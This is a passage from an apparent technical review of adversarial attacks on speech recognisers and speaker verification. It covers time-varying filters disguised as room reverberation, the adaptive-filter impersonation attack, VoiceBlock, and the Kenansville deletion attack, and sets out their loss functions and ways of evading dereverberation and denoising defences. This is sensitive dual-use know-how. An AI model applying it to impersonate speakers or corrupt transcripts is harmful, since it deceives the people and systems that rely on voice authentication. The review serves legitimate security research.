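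With a single microphone, a program can also track the filter instead of estimating it once. Evers and Hopgood (2008), in *Parametric modelling for single-channel blind dereverberation of speech from a moving speaker*, fit models with a limited number of coefficients to the moving case. A particle filter instead keeps many guesses about the speech and the room at once. With each new sample, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the sample well, copies the best ones and drops the rest. *Blind dereverberation of speech from moving and stationary speakers* uses a particle filter with one or several microphones. It reports a substantial reduction in reverberation for stationary speakers and extends the model to moving ones. It also reports that very few single-microphone methods existed for moving speakers. *Tracking of Spatially Dynamic Room Impulse Responses Along Locally Linearized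 Trajectories* (2025) is a more recent example of research on tracking. Tracking relies on the filter being more predictable than the speech, so it should work better against an imitation of walking than against a filter that changes arbitrarily.

Neural networks can use far more detailed knowledge of speech than a difference in rates of change. A 3 Hz swing in one band looks like speech rhythm if a program examines that band alone. But real syllables raise and lower many bands together in patterns that depend on the sound, and a network trained on thousands of hours of speech may learn which patterns are plausible. It can then select, from the pairs of speech and filter that fit a recording, one in which the speech is plausible. Researchers already use networks to estimate an RIR blindly, which is the subject of *DARAS* (2025). They also use them for dereverberation, which tries to remove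 the effect of a room. *A Hybrid Model for Weakly-Supervised Speech Dereverberation* cites BUDDy, a blind single-microphone method based on a diffusion model, which generates plausible sounds by removing noise step by step.

Such a network could undo a changing filter that CMN and RASTA leave untouched. It could also produce a plausible word that nobody said. An attacker who has a copy of the network can use it to search for a filter whose effect survives the repair, so we cannot tell from theory alone how much protection dereverberation gives.

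## Ordinary reverberation and movement: what listeners and recognisers do

An attack disguised as room sound relies on people's tolerance of real rooms. Recognisers also make errors in real rooms with no attacker present, so a designed filter has to cause more errors than a real room does to show that its design matters. Researchers have measured both the tolerance and the errors.

### Telling "stir" from "sir" in a room

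Reverberation harms some speech sounds much more than others. *Adaptation to Reverberation for Speech Perception* (Tsironis, Vlahou and colleagues, 2024) reviews 23 experiments on how people adjust to it. Reflections that arrive within 50 milliseconds of the direct sound strengthen it and so make speech easier to understand, while later reflections do the harm. Long vowels and strong hisses such as "s" survive late reverberation better than stop consonants such as "t", "p" and "k", which survive it poorly. A talker briefly closes the airway before releasing a stop, and the tail of the previous sound fills the short silence that would have identified the consonant.

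Watkins (2005), in *Perceptual compensation for effects of reverberation in speech identification*, based an experiment on that silence. He made a series of 11 test words that changed gradually from "sir" (step 0) to "stir" (step 10) and placed them in the phrase "next you'll get … to click on". He then added reverberation to the phrase and the test word separately, using RIRs from an office at distances of 0.32 metres ("near") and 10 metres ("far"). Listeners reported which word they heard. The result is the step at which they switched from "sir" to "stir", so a higher number means they needed a more distinct "t".

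In *Revisiting perceptual compensation for effects of reverberation in speech identification*, Nielsen and Dau (2010) repeated this with Watkins's recordings and six listeners. With a near phrase and a near word, the switch came at step 2.9. A far word in a near phrase moved it to 6.2, so several words that had sounded like "stir" now sounded like "sir". When the phrase was also far, the switch fell back to 3.2, although the test word was as reverberant as before.

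Watkins's explanation is that listeners learn from the phrase how much reverberation to expect and allow for it in the word. Nielsen and Dau suspected that the near phrase was causing the trouble instead. Dry speech rises and falls sharply in loudness, and hearing such large changes can make people less sensitive to a small dip just afterwards, such as the one that marks the "t". They tested this on 13 listeners by playing the far words after sounds that carried no information about the room:

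| Sound before the far test word | Switch from "sir" to "stir" |
|---|---|
| Near phrase | 5.3 |
| Far phrase | 3.7 |
| Silence | 3.7 |
| Steady noise | 3.3 |
| Noise of varying loudness | 4.1 |

Silence worked as well as the far phrase, which Watkins's account does not easily explain. But every test word in this experiment had the same far reverberation, so listeners could have got used to it from the words alone. Watkins and Raimond (2013), in *Perceptual Compensation When Isolated Test Words Are Heard in Room Reverberation*, therefore played isolated words whose reverberation varied unpredictably from trial to trial. The difficulty returned in full, even though there was no dry phrase to cause it. So masking by the phrase cannot be the whole explanation, and listeners probably do learn about the room, partly from the test words.

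The artificial in-between words make this effect look larger than it would be in conversation. In Nielsen and Dau's recordings, the far reverberation was easy to notice but left clear speech intelligible. *Perceptual compensation for the effects of reverberation on consonant identification* (Beeston, Brown and Watkins, 2014) used natural recordings by 20 talkers instead. Sixty listeners identified "sir", "skur", "spur" or "stir" in phrases such as "people note sir typically", and the talker and phrase changed every time. Listeners still often confused far words in near phrases, mostly with "sir", and most of these confusions again disappeared when the phrase was far too.

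They did so only if the recording kept enough of its high frequencies. Beeston and colleagues filtered the speech at several cut-offs, and the far phrase stopped helping once they removed everything above 2,000 Hz. People may therefore be less tolerant of reverberation in a muffled recording than these results suggest.

### When the room changes in mid-sentence

A changing filter can alter the reverberation while somebody is speaking. Beeston and colleagues tested something similar in another experiment, in which the phrase began near and switched to far shortly before a far test word. Forty listeners reported whether the word began with "s" or "st". With no far portion in the phrase, they often missed the "t". Their errors fell steadily as the far portion grew from 62.5 to 500 milliseconds, by which point most had disappeared. Longer portions weren't tested and might have helped more.

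This can work against an attacker, because a filter that suddenly adds a long reverberant tail to one word gives the listener no time to adjust and may mislead them as well as the machine. Nielsen and Dau's explanation leads to the same prediction, since the speech before the word is still dry.

Zahorik and his colleagues studied changes of room with background noise. In a typical experiment, listeners heard a sentence such as "Ready Baron go to blue one now" from in front and noise from the right, and had to report the colour and number. According to Tsironis and colleagues, hearing the start of the sentence in the same room improved intelligibility by about 20% when the reverberation time was around 1 second, but the benefit was negligible at 3 seconds. If the start came from a different room, performance could fall to the level for a colour and number heard on their own. The listeners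 had then lost the benefit of getting used to the room, but the speech was not unintelligible. The full benefit took between 0.85 and 2.7 seconds to develop, depending on the noise level.

Listening with both ears seems to matter in the noise experiments. In one, word recognition improved by 18% with both ears, but only two of the 14 listeners improved with one ear. Watkins found compensation with one ear too, and nobody has settled why the results differ. A single-microphone recording has no differences between the ears, so the noise experiments may overstate how well people would adapt to such a recording.

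Vlahou, Ueno and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration of Consonant Perception to Room Reverberation*, left out the noise and used two very reverberant rooms, with reverberation times of about 2.5 and 3 seconds. Nine people in each of two experiments identified the consonant in a final syllable after hearing two or four other syllables. The earlier syllables came from the same room, came from the other room or were dry (without reverberation). Tsironis and colleagues put the advantage of staying in the same room at 5% to 7% for the less reverberant room and 1% to 2% for the other. Switching from the other room impaired identification about as much as switching from dry speech, and doubling the number of earlier syllables made no difference.

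Listeners don't seem to need the exact pattern of echoes to compensate for reverberation. Watkins found that compensation persisted when the phrase came from one room and the test word from another. Beeston and colleagues cite an experiment in which it persisted even after the researchers reversed the sign of a random half of the samples in the RIR. People may be judging how much late sound there is, and Watkins suggests they do this from the tails at the ends of sounds. An inverse filter, by contrast, depends on the exact echoes, and a few centimetres of movement can spoil it. Although the researchers did not choose their changes to mislead anyone, these results suggest that a filter might change many details of a room's response without bothering a listener, provided the overall amount of reverberation stays roughly the same.

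Tolerance also varies with the listener. Tsironis and colleagues describe a test using Japanese words that differ in vowel length, which reverberation tends to increase. Changing the room at random from trial to trial affected the answers of 10 non-native listeners but not those of 11 native listeners. A listening test with only native speakers could miss such an effect.

The experiments in the review switch between fixed rooms or fixed distances, so they test abrupt changes rather than continuous movement. Everyday experience suggests that people cope easily with someone who walks about while talking, but these studies do not measure how easily.

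### Getting used to a steady colouring

Listeners also partly discount the steady colouring that a room or a telephone gives to speech. Vlahou and colleagues describe this as a shift in which listeners rely less on the parts of the spectrum that stay constant and more on those that vary. For instance, if a telephone line strengthened frequencies near 2,000 Hz, its users would rely less on those frequencies to identify vowels. An experiment reviewed by Tsironis and colleagues measured such a shift in 63 listeners, who identified vowels on a scale from "ee" to "oo".

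The result resembles cepstral mean normalisation, which subtracts whatever stays constant in the recording. The adjustment is not specific to reverberation or even to speech. It depends on the colouring being stable, so there is little reason to expect people to discount a colouring that changes several times a second.

### Current recognisers in simulated rooms

The most detailed recent measurements for speech recognisers come from *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a public benchmark of 15,637 recordings. The team recorded 15 people reading English sentences in a room without echoes, kept 889 of the recordings, and convolved them with simulated RIRs from 14 furnished rooms, including living rooms, offices, classrooms and restaurants. The reverberation time averaged about 0.6 seconds, and the distance from talker to microphone averaged about 4 metres. The test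 audio stays private so that developers cannot train on it.

Each simulated scene also contains one or two sources of background noise and the faint noise of the recording device. The amount of noise that reaches the microphone depends on the room, so Saini and colleagues measure the SNR after simulating the whole scene, and only while the talker is speaking. They call it high at 14 dB or more, mid from 8 to 12 dB, and low from −2 to 6 dB. They discard scenes that fall between these ranges.

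They tested 24 openly available systems, including Whisper and compressed versions of it, Parakeet, Canary, OWSM, Moonshine, recognisers based on wav2vec 2.0, and Granite Speech, which passes encoded speech to a large language model. They excluded commercial services that run only on their owners' computers, because testing them would mean sending them the private audio. The published summary covers the 15 leading systems as a group and does not rank them by name, because the ranking changes as new models arrive.

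On the original dry recordings, the 15 systems performed almost equally well, with an average WER of 4.4% and a range from 3.8% to 5.4%. In the simulated rooms with a stationary talker, the average was 10.1% when the SNR was high. It doubled to 20.5% in the mid range and doubled again, to 41.3%, in the low range. Every condition with reverberation also has noise, so these figures do not separate the two effects. But the noise is weak at high SNR, so most of the increase from 4.4% to 10.1% probably comes from the room.

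Smaller recognisers can do much worse than the leading systems. At low SNR the two smallest Whisper models, tiny and base, had WERs of 137% and 117%, because they repeated phrases or made up whole sentences during quiet or noisy stretches. Researchers often attack these models because they need little compute. A nonsensical transcript from one of them in a noisy room is not evidence that anyone has tampered with the sound.

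Simulated rooms are useful only if they affect recognisers' error rates in much the same way as real rooms. Saini and colleagues measured 44 RIRs in a single office and simulated the same positions, with bare walls, with furniture and with sound-absorbing panels, which gave reverberation times of about 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 seconds. The average WER was similar, at 29.0% with the measured responses and 27.7% with the simulated ones, but the difference was much larger for some of the weaker systems, in one case 12.7 percentage points. Most of the team works for Treble Technologies, which makes the simulator they used, so an independent check would be useful. The study also covers only fixed positions, so it does not validate the simulated movement.

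### What a moving talker adds

For a moving talker, FFASR replaces the fixed RIR with the changing filter h(t, k) defined earlier. The simulator computes responses at points along a path through the room, and the software interpolates between them in the frequency domain. The talker covers the whole path during 6 seconds of speech, while the noise sources stay still. Saini and colleagues chose this method because, in an earlier comparison of three such methods, listeners judged its output the most similar to recordings of real moving sources.

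The filter moves to a new point on the path every 64 milliseconds. Someone walking at 1 metre per second would cover about 6 centimetres in that time, which is further than the talker in the earlier two-position example had to move. Interpolation between points therefore has to fill in the fastest changes in the interference between echoes, and it may not get all of them right.

The results for the 15 leading systems, with the range across systems in brackets:

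| SNR at the microphone | WER, talker still | WER, talker moving | Average increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (14 dB or more) | 10.1% (6.7–15.1) | 11.5% (8.2–16.8) | 1.3 points |
| Mid (8 to 12 dB) | 20.5% (13.9–29.5) | 23.2% (15.3–32.3) | 2.7 points |
| Low (−2 to 6 dB) | 41.3% (28.4–57.0) | 43.5% (30.7–60.0) | 2.2 points |

Movement raised the error rate of all 15 systems at every noise level, but always by less than 5 points, and noise matters far more. The average increase was largest at mid SNR, which surprised Saini and colleagues, who had expected movement to do the most harm at low SNR. They suggest that heavy noise hides the effect of movement, while at high SNR the recognisers have little accuracy to lose. They did not test this explanation.

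They also warn against treating the difference between the moving and still results as the effect of movement, because a talker who moves closer to the microphone or further away changes the SNR. For example, a still scene with an SNR of 9 dB would count as mid. If the talker walks away from the microphone, the SNR might drop to 5 dB, and the moving version would count as low. The still and moving mid groups therefore do not contain exactly the same scenes, and part of the difference in WER may come from a difference in noise.

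Saini and colleagues consider this problem minor because each moving group has about 1,800 recordings and its SNRs are closely aligned with those of the still group. But a difference of just one decibel between the moving and still groups could account for the entire increase in WER at mid SNR. The middles of the mid and low ranges are 8 dB apart, and the average WER differs by 20.8 points between them, or about 2.6 points per decibel. The paper's confidence intervals exclude zero, but they would not reveal such a shift because they describe the variation between systems. Every system transcribes the same recordings, so a slightly noisier moving group would raise the WER of all of them.

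Even if the overall SNRs matched perfectly, the SNR could still vary within an utterance. If the talker spends half of the utterance at 12 dB and the other half at 6 dB, the overall SNR is about 10 dB, because the louder half contributes most of the energy. A recogniser then has to transcribe half of the words at a worse SNR than the label indicates. So some of the increase may come from the talker's changing loudness relative to the noise rather than from the changing pattern of echoes. I'd put most weight on the effect being small, and much less on the exact figures.

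 Both the figures and their doubts concern typical movement. The benchmark estimates an average over the filters that ordinary rooms and paths produce:

average of WER(f(h ∗ x)) over natural filters h

An attacker looks for a maximum over every filter that a listener would accept:

maximum of WER(f(h ∗ x)) over acceptable filters h

Here x is the speech, f is the recogniser and ∗ stands for filtering, whether fixed or changing. If the acceptable filters include the natural ones, the maximum cannot be lower than the average, so FFASR gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage. The maximum can be far higher than the average. In Olivier and Raj's tests of added noise, an optimised perturbation did more harm than random noise with many times its amplitude. A recogniser that loses only 2 points when the talker walks could still fail badly on a filter that changes at the same speed but follows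 a pattern chosen to cause errors.

The figures for natural conditions are still a useful baseline. A filter that raises a recogniser's WER from 4% to 10% on clean files degrades recognition no more than an ordinary furnished room with a little noise. A fair test of an attack would therefore compare the optimised filter with random filters of the same length, strength and rate of change.

### People and machines on the same recordings

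FFASR had no human listeners, and the "sir" and "stir" experiments did not test current recognisers, so their results cannot be compared. Kingsbury and Morgan gave the same hallway recordings to people and recognisers. The people made far fewer errors, but those recognisers are now decades old.

*Perceptual compensation for the effects of reverberation on consonant identification* (Brown, Beeston and Palomäki, 2012) also compared listeners with a recogniser, this one designed to imitate human compensation. It was a hidden Markov model, an older type of recogniser that treats speech as a sequence of hidden states. It combined two models of reverberant speech, weighted according to the amount of reverberation in the first 500 milliseconds of the recording. Its confusions between consonants closely matched those of the listeners, and it too did better when the earlier speech had the right reverberation.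 A machine can therefore adjust to a room in much the same way as people seem to. But because this recogniser set its weights from the start of the recording, they would be wrong if the room changed later in the sentence.

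## Software experiments with filters optimised frame by frame

In FFASR, the path of a simulated talker determined how the filter changed. An attacker can instead use gradient descent to choose the changes. O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues did this in *Effective and Inconspicuous Over-the-Air Adversarial Examples with Adaptive Filtering* (2021). They attacked a speaker verification model, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person, by making one person's recording pass as another's. The attack is not designed to change the transcript, and they mention speech recognition only as future work. But the method of building the filter doesn't depend on the task, so an attack on transcription could work the same way.

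### Building the filter

The attack cuts a recording into frames of 1,024 samples, or 64 milliseconds, and gives each frame its own filter. O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues, in *Audio adversarial examples with adaptive filtering*, explain the steps:

1. The program chooses 128 numbers, one for each frequency band, which set how much the filter strengthens or weakens that band.
2. An inverse Fourier transform turns these numbers into an impulse response.
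3. The program multiplies the response by a Hann window, a bell-shaped curve that fades it to zero at both ends. This also smooths the gains across neighbouring frequencies.
4. It convolves the response with the frame, by multiplying their spectra.
5. It fades the filtered frames into one another and adds them up, a procedure called overlap-add. Without it, the filter would jump at the frame boundaries and could cause clicks.

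The technique comes from sound synthesis. *A Review of Differentiable Digital Signal Processing for Music & Speech Synthesis* (2023) describes an earlier synthesiser that shapes white noise with a similar frame-by-frame filter. Every step is differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change in any of the 128 numbers affects the attacked model's output, and adjust the filter directly by gradient descent.

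A four-second clip has 63 frames, so the whole filter consists of 63 × 128 = 8,064 numbers. That is about an eighth of the 64,000 samples that an additive attack on the same clip can set separately. With so few settings, the filter cannot produce most waveforms, whereas a time-varying filter with no limits can produce almost any.

The filter still changes too fast for the standard corrections to remove its effect. Its settings change about 15.6 times a second, so the gain in a band can rise and fall up to 7.8 times a second, a range that includes typical syllable rates.

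The effect is closer to somebody rapidly adjusting an equaliser than to the acoustics of a room. If the 128 bands are evenly spaced up to 8,000 Hz, they are about 63 Hz apart, which limits the impulse response to about 16 milliseconds, whereas a room's response often lasts half a second. The search also does not require successive filters to follow the path of a moving talker. AdvReverb, a later attack, optimises a reverberant response instead.

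### Two losses and a limit

The verification model turns each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice. It accepts two recordings as the same person if the cosine distance D between their embeddings is below a threshold τ. This distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The attack uses the loss

L_adv = max(0, D − τ + κ)

where D is the distance between the filtered recording and the person to be impersonated. O'Reilly and colleagues set the margin κ to 0.5, so the loss reaches zero only when D is at least 0.5 below the threshold. The margin gives the attack something to lose when a loudspeaker and a room distort the sound.

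A second loss keeps the result close to the original recording. For each frame, it compares the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact description of the spectrum, before and after filtering:

L_aux = Σₜ (1 − cos(MFCC of filtered frame t, MFCC of original frame t))

The Carlini and Wagner attack adds its two losses together and needs a constant to balance them, whereas this search reduces one loss at a time. While L_adv is above zero, each step improves the impersonation. Once L_adv reaches zero, the steps reduce L_aux until L_adv rises above zero again.

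After every step, the program also shrinks the filter if necessary, so that the square root of the sum of its squared settings is at most 40. If all 8,064 settings are equal in size, each can be about 0.45. The search can instead change a few bands and frames more and leave the rest nearly untouched. The limit applies to the filter and does not directly restrict how much the waveform can change.

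O'Reilly and colleagues used expectation over transformation so that the attack would still work after playback. At each of the 8,000 steps, they applied new random distortions, including a recorded RIR, a time shift of up to 150 milliseconds, and background noise that ranged from 5 dB louder than the speech to 10 dB quieter.

### Passing as someone else

O'Reilly and colleagues tested 400 white-box, targeted attacks on four-second clips from LibriSpeech, ten from each of 40 speakers. For each clip, they randomly chose a person to impersonate. They tried each attack under 2,000 new simulated distortions, then played 40 of the attacks through a small Bluetooth loudspeaker to a laptop in a room of 3.3 by 3.6 metres.

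The experiments included, for comparison, an additive attack that hides its noise by psychoacoustic masking. It is a version of the transcription attack from *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), with a new loss for speaker verification.

| | Additive attack with masking | Adaptive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Success in simulated rooms | 94.1% | 96.9% |
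| Success at 1 m | 92.5% | 100% |
| Success at 3.5 m | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Listeners judged it closer to the original | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Largest change to any sample (L∞ norm) | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Overall change to the waveform (L2 norm) | 1.97 | 6.59 |

Without an attack, the model misidentified the speaker as the chosen person in 0.006% of simulated trials and never in the real room, so the filter caused the errors. The two attacks were about equally effective in this one room. The gap between them at 1 metre comes from only three of the 40 recordings, which chance could easily explain.

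For the listening test, 30 people recruited online judged each of the 40 pairs. They could listen to the original and both attacks as often as they liked, then chose the attack that sounded more like the original. O'Reilly and colleagues excluded anyone who failed one of the four control questions.

The listeners compared two altered recordings, so the changes may have been audible in both. In the listening tests for *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, 83% of evaluators heard noise in the masked examples built to survive a room, compared with 6% for clean recordings. Listeners could prefer an attack to examples like these by two to one and still notice it easily. However, a person who overhears an attack has no original to compare it with, which makes detection harder than in this test. Nobody asked the listeners whether the filtered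 speech sounded like ordinary speech in a room.

The published recordings suggest why listeners preferred the filter. In one example, the additive attack adds noise to the silence at the end, but the filter does not, because there is nothing there to amplify. Interactive Audio Lab's *Audio Examples* also include an additive attack with the same loss and optimisation procedure as the filter, and describe its perturbation as clearly audible. This attack is a useful control because it differs from the filter only in the form of the change, but the listening test did not include it.

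### Why waveform distance misjudges a filter

Listeners found the filter attack closer to the original than the additive attack, even though it changed the waveform more. Its average change, measured by the L2 norm, was 3.3 times as large, which corresponds to an SNR about 10 dB lower.

The L2 norm, like the SNR, does not measure how a difference sounds. Turning a recording down by 1 dB shrinks every sample by about 11%, so the difference between the two versions is a copy of the speech at 11% of its amplitude, which gives an SNR of 19 dB. Few people would notice this change, but steady hiss with the same SNR and L2 norm is plainly audible in every pause. A filter mostly produces differences like the volume change, since its output in each band follows the speech in that band.

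Distance is still informative when two attacks make the same kind of change. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023) found that listeners' ratings of speech with added noise improved steadily as the noise became quieter, although it rejects SNR and norms as direct measures of perception across different kinds of sound. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) compared additive attacks on transcription with and without a masking model. The masking model improved both the SNR and the results of a study with 25 listeners, but it also produced transcripts further from the chosen phrase. Distance does not work for ranking a filter against added noise or for certifying that a filter is inaudible.

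A change with a tiny L2 norm could also make a listener hear another word. For example, a filter that deepens the short gap before a "t", or weakens the faint burst after it, changes the total energy very little.

An attacker could replace the norm with a better model of hearing. In *A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences* (2020), Manocha, Finkelstein and colleagues trained a network on people's judgements of whether two recordings differed, using recordings altered with noise, reverberation and compression. The network is differentiable, so it could replace L_aux. They built it because existing automated measures often match people's judgements poorly when differences are barely audible, and these differences matter most to an attacker. A search that optimises against any such measure may also find changes that people can hear but the measure misses.

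### VoiceBlock: a filter for live calls

The 2021 attack needs 8,000 optimisation steps for every clip, so it cannot be used during a conversation. A year later, in *VoiceBlock*, O'Reilly, Bugler and colleagues trained a network to choose the filter as the user speaks. They wanted to stop mass surveillance systems from identifying callers by their voices, while still letting people on the call recognise them.

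VoiceBlock processes audio in 16-millisecond frames and starts a new one every 8 milliseconds. An encoder extracts pitch, loudness, the mel spectrum and information about which speech sound is present. It also receives an embedding of the user's voice, made in advance from less than a minute of speech. Two recurrent layers, which carry information forward from earlier frames, then turn these features into 128 filter settings. The last stage builds and applies the filter much as in the 2021 attack, but has no trainable parameters.

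Each gain must stay between 0.5 and 1.5, so the filter can weaken a band by at most 6 dB or strengthen it by at most 3.5 dB. O'Reilly and colleagues say filtering can only amplify or weaken frequencies already present in the speech. This is strictly true only for a fixed filter, but the limits on the gains and the gradual fades between frames keep any new frequencies weak.

To filter each frame, the network also uses the next five, so the delay is at least 56 milliseconds. O'Reilly and colleagues cite 130 milliseconds as acceptable for a good call. On an Apple M1 processor, the program takes about 8 milliseconds to process 40 milliseconds of speech. Removing the five later frames cuts the minimum delay to 16 milliseconds and weakens the attack only slightly, with the attacked model identifying the right speaker 4% of the time instead of 3%.

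Training took 40 minutes on three graphics cards. One loss pushes the filtered voice away from the user's embedding, and another penalises changes to the waveform and spectrogram. The attack is untargeted, so it succeeds if the system identifies the voice as anyone other than the user.

O'Reilly and colleagues compared VoiceBlock with three other ways to disguise a voice. The first loops two seconds of optimised noise under the speech. The second, spectral gating, removes the weaker frequency components from every frame. The third simply adds white noise 10 dB louder than the speech. They measured speaker recognition among 1,251 people from VoxCeleb1, a collection of interview recordings, and transcription by wav2vec 2.0 on LibriSpeech:

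| | Right speaker named, model used in training | Right speaker named, unseen model | WER, wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99% | 96% | 1% |
| VoiceBlock | 3% | 35% | 2% |
| Looped noise | 9% | 48% | 16% |
| Spectral gating | 2% | 3% | 50% |
| White noise | 16% | 0% | 100% |

The last column is the most relevant to transcription. VoiceBlock changes the speech many times a second and almost eliminates correct speaker identification, yet it adds only one percentage point to the WER. A rapidly changing filter is therefore not harmful to a recogniser in itself. This WER may be somewhat lower than it would be on unfamiliar speech, because the recordings come from a training portion of LibriSpeech, which was used to train the standard English versions of wav2vec 2.0. More importantly, O'Reilly and colleagues did not optimise the filter to cause transcription errors, and used the WER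 to show that the speech stayed intelligible.

The listening test was small, but it supports the claim that VoiceBlock has good sound quality. Of 20 recruits, four failed a hearing check and nine rated the white-noise version above clean speech. Excluding them left seven people and 140 sets of ratings. These listeners preferred VoiceBlock to the other three methods and rated it close to the unaltered recordings. One statistical test found a significant difference from clean speech (p = 0.024) and another did not (p = 0.071). O'Reilly and colleagues' description, "virtually indistinguishable", is generous because it rests on seven listeners who rated quality and were not asked to identify the altered recordings.

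O'Reilly and colleagues also checked whether processing on the way to the recogniser would undo the attack, by passing every recording through Demucs, a neural network that cleans up speech. Correct identification rose from 14% to 87% for the looped noise, but only from 2% to 4% for VoiceBlock. Demucs can separate noise from a voice, but VoiceBlock adds no separate noise. They had not trained Demucs to reverse adversarial filters, so the test doesn't show that a network trained to do so would fail.

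Another test found a weakness in VoiceBlock. When the surveillance system's stored examples of each person had also been filtered, it named the right speaker 78% of the time. When half of the examples had been filtered, the figure was 51%. The filter evidently changes a given voice in a consistent way that a system can learn. A recogniser trained on filtered speech might also learn to transcribe it, but a speaker identification test can't show that.

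VoiceBlock can alter speech only if it passes through the user's device. This works for a call, but when a voice travels across a room to somebody else's microphone, a loudspeaker can only add sound to it and cannot filter it. Real-time attacks on transcription therefore tend to use added noise, which has to be chosen before the upcoming words are known. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) still describes the problem this way, with a perturbation computed from the speech so far and limited in energy. O'Reilly and colleagues note that an earlier attack of this type, Neural Voice Camouflage, left the first 2.5 seconds of speech unprotected and made conspicuous noise.

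### Attacks on transcription that resemble filtering

The name of the "equalization-based" attack suggests a filter against speech recognition. In fact Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond L_p clipping*, equalise an added signal and leave the speech itself unfiltered. Their program first computes a noise-like perturbation from the gradient. It then splits this into time frames and frequencies, and sets the strength of each component to the masking threshold, the level below which the speech should hide it:

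Δ′ = M · Δ/|Δ|

Here Δ is a component of the perturbation and M is the threshold at its time and frequency. Dividing by |Δ| removes the component's old magnitude and keeps its phase. The program converts the result back into a waveform, scales it and adds it to the speech, then repeats the process.

This targeted, white-box attack over the line made DeepSpeech, a recogniser that starts from a spectrogram, produce exactly the chosen phrase in 100% of cases. Against Wav2Letter, which takes the raw waveform, it succeeded in 76%. In a test with 100 listeners and six pairs of recordings, at least 83% judged the Carlini and Wagner version of each pair to be the noisier one. These results are evidence for masking as a way to shape noise, but not about whether a changing filter could force a phrase, because the added signal does not have to follow the speech.

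An older attack, from *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019), comes closer to a filter. It deletes the weakest frequency components from a word or a single speech sound, which amounts to multiplying each component by zero or one. This acts as a filter within the altered stretch, and the filter changes over time because the rest of the sentence is unchanged. The attack is black-box and needs at most 15 queries to find a good cut-off, deleting more if the recogniser still gets the word right and less if it errs.

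The attack made each of five recognisers, including two from Google, mistranscribe at least 85% of a set of 1,000 common words, at distortion levels where Abdullah and colleagues considered the speech comprehensible. In whole sentences, they altered one speech sound of about 31 milliseconds by dropping half of its components. One such change made Facebook's Wit service transcribe "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" as "nope". They estimated that a single altered sound would make Wit mistranscribe about seven of the next ten words, but Google's standard model only two.

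People coped much better with the altered audio, though perhaps not perfectly. Sixty-one participants transcribed a conversation by phone and got 90% of the altered parts right, against 98% of the unaltered ones. Abdullah and colleagues report no significant difference because p was 0.024 and they had set their threshold at 0.01, but the difference would have been significant at the more common threshold of 0.05. Their test of comprehensible distortion also relied on mean squared error, another waveform distance. When O'Reilly and colleagues extended the method to a live stream by gating every frame, listeners rated the quality far below VoiceBlock's.

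These results show that speech recognisers in 2019 relied on weak parts of the spectrum that people could do without, and a filter can exploit that reliance. Whisper and other current models may not share it, since they learned from much more varied audio.

A more recent attack, described in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), changes the features that a speech network extracts from a recording, then builds a new waveform with a vocoder, a program that generates speech from features. The resulting speech misled Whisper models and recognisers based on connectionist temporal classification, including models that the search had not used. The attack also adds no explicit noise signal, but it has far more freedom than a filter with 128 gains per frame because a vocoder can change pitch, timing and timbre together.

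### One filter for the whole recording

In 2026, Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues tested a much simpler filter in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*. It multiplies each band of a mel spectrogram by its own number, which stays the same in every frame. They call it a band-pass filter, but it can raise or lower any band. They start with every number at 1, keep each between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and use projected gradient descent to find values that make a classifier fail.

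One of the attacked classifiers used 64 bands and the other 128, so the attacker could adjust only 64 or 128 numbers for a whole recording. Dettmer and colleagues tested the classifiers on environmental sounds, musical instruments and SpeechCommands, a collection of 35 spoken keywords. Accuracy fell substantially on all three, even at small values of ε. The results at large values are less informative about natural-sounding changes, because at ε = 1 the filter can set every band to zero and erase the recording.

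They also compared an optimised filter with random filters of the same maximum strength, a comparison that FFASR's measurements make necessary. The optimised filters did significantly more damage in five of the six combinations of classifier and dataset. The exception was one of the two classifiers on musical instruments. The damage therefore depends on which filter is used, not just on filtering itself.

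The 2021 attack, VoiceBlock and *Malafide* (2023) all preceded the work of Dettmer and colleagues, who believe theirs is the first on such filter-based attacks. *Malafide* optimised a fixed filter to get artificial speech past deepfake detectors, with no explicit constraint on speech quality. Dettmer and colleagues limit their filter and provide audio examples, but leave a listening test to future work.

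Dettmer and colleagues did not try cepstral mean normalisation, a simple defence against a fixed filter of this kind. They retrained one classifier on filtered examples, which made it considerably more robust, but the retraining took up to ten times as long on the larger datasets.

### What carries over to transcription

| Attack | What it changes | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive filter (2021) | The speech, with a changing filter | Speaker verification |
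| VoiceBlock (2022) | The speech, with a changing filter | Speaker recognition |
| Band-pass filter study (2026) | The spectrogram, with a fixed filter | Keywords, instruments, everyday sounds |
| Kenansville (2019) | Weak components in short stretches of speech | Transcription, speaker identification |
| Equalization-based attack (2021) | An added signal | Transcription |
| *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) | Speech features, followed by resynthesis | Transcription |

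None of these experiments optimised a smoothly changing filter against a transcript, but there are few technical obstacles to doing so. An attacker would keep the filter from 2021 and replace L_adv with the recogniser's own loss. O'Reilly and colleagues came close to this when they trained a version of VoiceBlock to preserve wav2vec 2.0's internal features, which required computing how the filter settings affected those features. An attack on transcription could use the same calculation to push the features away from their original values.

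It is much less clear how well the attack would work against a speech recogniser. Speaker verification is a favourable target for a filter because the shape of the throat and mouth gives a voice its characteristic spectrum, which a filter alters directly. The model also condenses four seconds of audio into one embedding, so small changes in many frames can add up. A speech recogniser has to transcribe the same words from voices with very different spectra, so training makes it ignore some of what the filter changes. The success rates of 90% and more therefore cannot be used to estimate the WER that a similar filter would cause.

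Attacks on speech recognition also risk changing the words that people hear, which is hardly a problem in speaker verification. People identify vowels mainly by the positions of a few peaks in the spectrum. A filter strong enough to move those peaks could change the word for the recogniser, but probably for people as well. The attacker has to find cues that the machine relies on and people don't, as in the Kenansville attack.

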